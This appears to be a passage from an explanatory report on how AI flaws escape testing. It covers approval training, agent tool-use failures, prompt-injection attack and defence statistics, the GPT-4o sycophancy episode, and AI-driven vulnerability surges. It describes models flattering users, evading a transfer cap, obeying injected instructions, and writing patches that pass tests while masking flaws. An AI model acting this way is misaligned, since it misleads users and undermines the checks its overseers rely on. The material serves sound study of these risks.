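Fast progress also makes warning thresholds harder to use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold gives less warning if people are still debating in November whether a model crossed it in July.

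### Wentworth's argument about trial and error

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives a general reason to worry about flaws that testing does not reveal. His argument runs as follows:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, and this works well.
2. If people can see the problems in AI alignment, they can probably fix them in the same way, or at least avoid making them worse.
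3. If AI does kill everyone, it will therefore probably be because something stopped trial and error from working.
4. People who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the situations in which that happens.

Trial and error could fail because AI capability jumps so suddenly that developers get only one attempt, or because a model behaves well to deceive them. Wentworth thinks simpler reasons for failure are more robust. One is that people may not know what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage and gets one that works perfectly, but never asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Another is that harm can take a long time to appear. Engines ran more smoothly on leaded petrol, and only a large test lasting decades would have shown the harm to people.

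His most disputed claim is that training on human approval is "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods. He compares it to a software company that rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on a manager's screen. The programmers can earn the reward by making the program fail silently. Similarly, a model trained on people's ratings learns to avoid the faults that raters notice, while the faults they overlook remain.

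Suppose a model has 100 kinds of fault and raters can recognise 90 of them. Perfect training on their ratings would remove those 90. The model would be much better, but raters couldn't recognise any of the 10 faults that remained. If one of those is catastrophic, developers will have lost the visible faults that might have made them cautious.

Wentworth considers the objection that companies routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology, so hidden problems could cause disasters but not extinction.

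The step from the second premise to the third is weak, because people often leave known problems unfixed. Many owners of Texas power plants did so after the 2011 freeze, and TEPCO built no extra defences after its 2008 tsunami calculation. The same could happen with AI, particularly if a repair makes a model less useful or delays its release.

Training that doesn't rely on human approval can also hide failures. Google's accidental penalty hid shortcuts without anyone rating the answers by hand. And training on approval does not hide everything it encourages, since users quickly noticed the flattery in a 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

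### What developers can learn beforehand

Critics of arguments like Wentworth's accept that developers must succeed on the first attempt with a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but argue that they can still learn useful things before then. Researchers can build small models with a deliberate flaw and see which methods detect it. They can also study how flaws arise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), for instance, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make an undesirable trait more common. Trial and error also exposed hidden problems in Schoen and colleagues' experiments on o3 and in Google's comparison of two training runs.

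Bowkis and colleagues explain why such results may not be enough. In physics, later experiments usually correct a mistaken conclusion, but in alignment, one could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone corrects it. Researchers must also judge whether a result from a weak model will hold for a stronger one, and they can't check that judgement safely. The critics are right that there is plenty to learn, but a method that works on a planted flaw has been tested, like Ariane 5's guidance units, under conditions that may not match its later use.

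Trial and error can also work to varying degrees. How well it works depends partly on how much each new model differs from the last one that people understood. Developers can limit that difference by increasing capability in smaller steps, and they can test a new model in isolation and release it to a few users first. There may also be a series of models that each carry somewhat more risk, rather than a single critical attempt. This reply answers Wentworth better than the first because it treats the conditions he fears as something people can change.

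Smaller steps take time, however, and a company that pauses between them may fall behind its competitors. If models improve twice as fast, a company that keeps its steps the same size has to check twice as often and has half as long to find out what each version does in use.

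## What wider deployment of AI changes

An AI model can start to fail even if nobody retrains it. As more people and firms adopt it, they connect it to new tools, give attackers a reason to study it and change their habits around it.

### Chat models put to work as agents

Developers train and test a language model's safety mostly in conversation, where it learns to refuse harmful requests. An agent also has tools, which are software functions it can call to do things like transfer money or open a patient's record. A firm that gives a chat model tools is reusing it in a new setting, so the model's good record in conversation is weak evidence of how it will act there.

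In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests, both in plain conversation and with tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as proceeding without a required approval.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in conversation | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools |
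|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe, so its low rate is less reassuring than it looks.

The researchers also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models that is linked to refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to the strength it had in conversation prevented only some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

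The wording of the requests changed along with the setting, because the versions with tools named the tool to use. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by using identical prompts in both settings. Their rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the cap. In conversation, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of baseline cases, and in 85% of cases that described the transfer ambiguously, for example as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model refused in conversation to move $2,000 but made two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool.

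Those are older open models, but six leading models from early 2026 had a similar weakness. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP* that a model could refuse a request in words and carry it out with a tool in the same exchange. The models' behavior depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions written by the firm deploying the model. When the prompt included a safety reminder, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73% of exchanges. When the prompt encouraged tool use, it avoided them in only 16%, and it made a forbidden call in 79% of the exchanges where its final reply was a refusal. Most of the requests used tricks meant to get around safety training, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but they show that a firm can undo much of a model's tested safety with a few sentences about being proactive.

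Software that blocked the forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models did not attempt those calls measurably less often. A firm that counts only completed violations won't learn how much it depends on the block, just as the hospital didn't know how much it depended on its pharmacist.

Newer models do better, at least on simple tests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models alone and inside five software packages that turn a model into a scientific agent. GPT-5.2 answered 2% of plainly worded harmful requests alone and 72% inside one of the packages. No package raised the rate for the much newer GPT-6 Luna. But when an attacking program kept rewording the requests, it succeeded against GPT-6 Luna 2% of the time without a package and 8–30% with one.

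*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment (2026)* argues that refusal training is the wrong kind of method for agents. A model can learn to recognise a threatening letter because the letter is harmful in itself. But deleting a customer's record may be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the user authorised it, and the text the model sees may not show this. The paper recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and enforcing them outside the model. This is good advice, but missing information can't be the whole explanation, because in Yu and colleagues' test the limit was in the prompt and the model could state it correctly.

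### Agents that read what strangers write

Agents often read web pages, emails and documents from people their users don't know. In a prompt injection, one of these contains instructions for the agent, often in text that people can't see. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A program can send a database its command and a user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives the firm's instructions, the user's request and the web page as a single stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Training can teach the model to give the web page less weight, but this is only a learned tendency and can fail. SMTP also accepted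 messages without verifying who sent them, but engineers could later add signatures for mail servers to check. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and favours limiting what an agent can do while it reads a stranger's text.

Prompt injections are already on the web, though they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. They searched for known phrases, so they would have missed injections worded differently. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections they found. Across the whole study, common aims included protecting content and identifying AI visitors. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and their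 operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop.

Because injections are rare, even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. The best detector in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a small model trained for the job, wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. At that rate, a million ordinary pages would produce about 13,500 false alarms and perhaps eight real ones. Filters built for conversation also work poorly here, according to *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models as agents.

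#### Success rates before and after defences

Anthropic has published several measurements for its browser agent. The first is from the August 2025 pilot, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who called the rate with safeguards "catastrophic". The second is from Anthropic's November 2025 account of its defences, and the rest are from its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Date | Attacks | Model | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
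|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | A program combining known techniques | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5, with November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5, with newer safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

Opus 4.5's results show how quickly such a figure can go out of date. In November 2025, the safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the stronger attacks, the best safeguards from that month stopped only about a twentieth. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also changed its grading and the model's settings between the tests.

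Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, so some targets must be much harder than others.

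Attackers can also learn from failure. Chen and colleagues collected 32,187 prompt injections from pages that a working browser agent had visited over about a year. The injections succeeded on a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When a program rewrote them using feedback from each failed attempt, the average success rate was 79%. Many attackers can buy the same agent their victim uses and practise on it, even though few can watch the victim's own agent fail.

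Opus 5 resists attacks better than Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent worked in 129 test scenarios. It also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By the 3/q rule, however, 129 independent trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%, and only for attacks like those in the test.

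### Many users, few models

Firms sometimes use a second AI model to check the first, or take a majority vote among several. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both erred picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Switching to more accurate models therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones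 more alike.

Some of this agreement has causes other than flaws in the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)* examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that flaws in the test caused some of the agreement on answers marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more likely than others to mislead people as well as models.

The effect on voting can still be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

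Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure unfair rejections. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to be judged fairly elsewhere than one would expect from the number of firms.

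Attackers also benefit from weaknesses that models share. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models and depended more on model family and training than on capability. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also worked on others 44–81% of the time.

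### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Many users encountered the fault at once. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. As with CrowdStrike's update, the number of identical copies determined how far the fault spread but did not cause it.

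OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

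The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small group of users and compared their responses with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

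The A/B test was a poor check because it and the new reward both measured what users liked at the time. A model that learned to please users would do well on both. A label and a chart printed by one program have the same problem. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

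Adding the reward was an internal change, but it did harm through feedback from use, because users' reactions shaped the model they were reacting to. Users' requests had also changed, with OpenAI writing that people sought deeply personal advice from ChatGPT more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in such advice than in help with computer code.

Lawsuits have since alleged much more serious harm from ChatGPT in general. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot had encouraged him. The company denied liability for his death.

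### Deployment as a way of finding flaws

OpenAI also drew a more hopeful lesson, that "real-world use helps us spot problems". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) likewise argues that tests before release cannot fully predict how a system will behave in use, and that users can report failures nobody expected. On this view, wide use is a safeguard because it exposes flaws early, while they are easy to fix.

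How well wider use exposes failures depends on how often people notice them. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, and people recognise and report one failure in 100. On average, 100 failures will occur by the time of the first report, however many people use the model. That takes ten days at 10 million uses a day, and nearly three years at 100,000. If the repair then takes two days, the widely used model fails about another 20 times, while the less used one probably doesn't fail at all. Wider use therefore brings the first report sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures before that report, and more failures occur during the repair.

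Many failures go unnoticed at first. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often months later. The sample is small and could be biased in either direction, because it leaves out both the failures nobody noticed and the many that staff caught too quickly for anyone to write about.

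The argument works best for an obvious fault in identical copies of a model, provided the developer releases the update in stages and can reverse it. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI still had the earlier version. A mistake that most models share is harder to find this way, because a user who compares two models' answers may see them agree.

When a firm reuses a system in a new setting, deployment helps expose latent failures only if it happens in that setting. The firm can start with a small trial that limits the agent to actions staff can undo and logs every action it attempts, including those the firm's software blocks.

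Deployment is a much weaker test against adversaries, because attackers have little reason to target an agent that handles nothing valuable. A first year with few attacks is therefore a poor guide to the years after firms connect the agent to their payments. Victims may also fail to notice a successful attack. In the public competition, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and each had to meet rules for concealing what the agent had done. Real attacks do help developers, and Anthropic adds those it finds to its training library. But by the time such attacks become common, firms may have built their work around agents with broad permissions, which would make the flaw expensive to fix.

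Use feedback shows up late when people react slowly. IBM's workload faults did not surface until customers' second year with the product. People may likewise take months to start relying on a model for decisions they used to make themselves, and they are unlikely to report a change they enjoy.

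## AI as a trigger for flaws in older systems and institutions

AI can also expose flaws in systems that contain no AI. Many older systems depend partly on the effort it takes to misuse or overload them. For example, a council can invite anyone to object to a building plan because few people will spend an evening writing an objection. The effort required hides the fact that the council could not read thousands of letters, and people easily overlook this protection because nobody planned it. If a language model can write a thousand objections in a few minutes, the protection disappears even though the council has changed nothing.

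People who use AI to look for failures they can benefit from are adversaries. If people instead use AI to submit more than the system can handle, the trigger is a regime shift, because AI would have become available whether or not the system existed.

### Software flaws found faster than before

Security researchers record publicly known software flaws in a shared list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 4,275 new entries in January 2026 and 17,223 in November. The total for those eleven months was about 106,000, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. About half of the entries with a severity score were high or critical in both January and November, so the increase was not confined to trivial flaws.

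*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the flood of CVEs to people searching for flaws with AI. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) adds that organisations have also been clearing backlogs and looking at open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before. In either case, the count measures how fast people find and publish flaws, not how fast programmers create them.

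Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, which VulnCheck puts at a steady 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws by mid-November. If that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of flaws attackers use also doubles. Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws had risen by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when it counted 127 in the whole year (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

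All these figures may understate the eventual total, because attacks take time to appear. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's monthly counts, more than 40% of the flaws published by mid-November were less than 80 days old.

### The repair backlog

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. It also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of some of the results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's analysis of the figures for 2 November:

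| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total had grown by nearly 12,000 since 8 September, while the number of fixes had grown by 15.

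The ledger probably misses many fixes, since VulnCheck itself found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes listed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Microsoft's monthly security releases covered an average of about 100 flaws before June and 1,415 in October. The backlog is therefore mainly a problem for open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers.

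Human review is the bottleneck. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then released a scanner that lets maintainers request results and do the checking themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every report.

This moves the work of checking reports to the maintainers. Suppose a volunteer receives ten reports a month, five of them real, and spends three hours checking each one, for a total of 30 hours. If false reports rise from five to 95 a month, the volunteer needs 300 hours to find the same five flaws.

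Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. In October, his project had already changed its rules to handle only serious flaws in private and ask people to post the rest publicly, where more volunteers can help. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below the new threshold. Attackers can read the public reports too, but for minor flaws the extra help is probably worth the risk.

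### Familiar weaknesses, cheaper attacks

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software written to test an organisation's defences, and running it on cheap open models or through illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

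Both observations make sense if the weaknesses were latent flaws and the trigger was that they became easier to find. One of the NCSC's examples is a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes. If a firm has left a key in one of 10,000 places, a person who checks one place a minute needs up to 167 hours to find it, or about a month's work. Fifty agents dividing the search and working at the same speed need less than three and a half hours.

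Firms had been able to neglect good security practice because few attackers would do the work needed to exploit the resulting weaknesses. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, blames vulnerabilities "that have been tolerated for far too long". Current AI attack tools are noisy, so defenders can detect them easily. If later tools are stealthier, a fall in detected attacks will not necessarily mean that attackers are less active.

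### Cryptography

Many codes are secure only because breaking them would take too much calculation. RSA, a common method for encrypting and signing data, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that this must be difficult. The main evidence is that mathematicians have tried for decades without finding a fast method for ordinary computers. A record without failures is weaker evidence when conditions change, as they have now that AI can also search for methods.

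In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many keys of this length at once. Security experts had long considered such keys too short, so the findings matter most for old equipment that nobody has updated.

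Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography on 5 December. They had told the US government about weaknesses that, by their account, pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without the details, but publishing the details could help attackers.

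Banks, phones and software updates may all rely on the same cryptographic code, so a serious flaw in it would cause a common-cause failure. A bank can switch to a stronger code, but anyone who recorded its old encrypted messages can still read them if the old code fails.

### Courts and music services

Courts generally assume that the cases a lawyer cites exist. This assumption used to be fairly safe, because inventing a convincing judgment took more work than finding a real one. A language model can invent one in seconds, and the lawyer may not realise it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a 2025 English High Court case, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

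The lawyers did not want the court to be misled, so they were not adversaries. Courts have responded mainly by enforcing lawyers' existing duty to check their sources. The High Court warned of contempt proceedings and referred lawyers to their regulators, and some American judges began requiring lawyers to declare their use of AI. Penalties may deter careless lawyers, but a court could also check citations itself. If looking up a case takes a minute, a clerk can confirm in 45 minutes whether all 45 cited cases exist. Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes much longer.

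Music streaming services had a similar hidden safeguard. They generally pay by the number of plays, so a fraudster can upload songs and have a program play them. A million plays of ten songs would attract attention, but a million plays spread over 10,000 songs is only 100 plays each. Making 10,000 songs used to be too much work for this fraud to be profitable.

The French streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so they account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. The policy depends on automatic detection, however, and fraudsters have a reason to make tracks that the detector misses.

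Much of the difference between these cases comes from how much work checking takes. Deezer can screen 90,000 tracks a day with software, and a court can quickly look up a citation. At curl, someone who understands the code has to study each report, so reports that are easy to produce cause more trouble there, even though far fewer arrive.

### AI as a repair tool

AI also reduces the expert work needed for some repairs that few owners could previously afford. In a project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026, Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Earlier proofs of this kind took experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, for example.

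A test shows that a program worked in the cases someone tried, but a proof covers every case within its assumptions. In the earlier model of testing and use, the proof shows that F, the set of conditions that cause a particular kind of failure, is empty. An attacker who searches within those assumptions will find no such failure, however easy the search is.

The proofs hold only under their assumptions. One shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It covers only single-threaded programs and does not show that their answers are correct. These limits work like a design basis, so an owner who reuses the library with larger inputs needs a new proof.

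AI-written repairs without such proofs are less dependable. In Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair six complex flaws. They seldom blocked every known attack without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but masked the underlying flaw instead of removing it. The six flaws were unusually hard to repair and both models now have successors, so these results don't show how often AI repairs fail in general.

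### Who gains first

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Evidence from the first half of 2026 was more encouraging. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. The rise in attacks since September makes Chismon's forecast look stronger, but a few months of attacks can't show whether AI will favour attackers in the long term.

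Cisco's researchers expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Whether it does depends on how many flaws new code adds. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers find and fix 10% of those remaining each month. If new code adds five flaws a month, the total will eventually fall to about 50, but if it adds 100 a month, the total will stay at 1,000. Developers therefore gain most if they also use AI to check new code before releasing it.

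Even a good repair can help attackers for a while, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI more for such comparisons than for finding unknown flaws. How quickly users install a fix then matters as much as how quickly developers produce it. If half of the remaining users install a fix every 30 days, about 95% of users are still exposed after two days, compared with 25% if half of the remaining users install it each day.

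Defenders are most likely to gain first where one organisation can find a flaw, write the repair and install it everywhere, as a company can with its own online service. Attackers have the advantage where volunteers write the repair and thousands of owners must each install it. Some suppliers have sped up their part of the work. The Next Web reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly fixes, and Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, adopted a two-week update cycle.

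System owners also need to fix flaws quickly. Since June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA has set federal agencies deadlines for fixing them, the shortest of which is three days. Each deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. According to Cornelißen, CrowdStrike found that when someone had published a working demonstration of an attack, 88% of the attacks began within 48 hours of publication.
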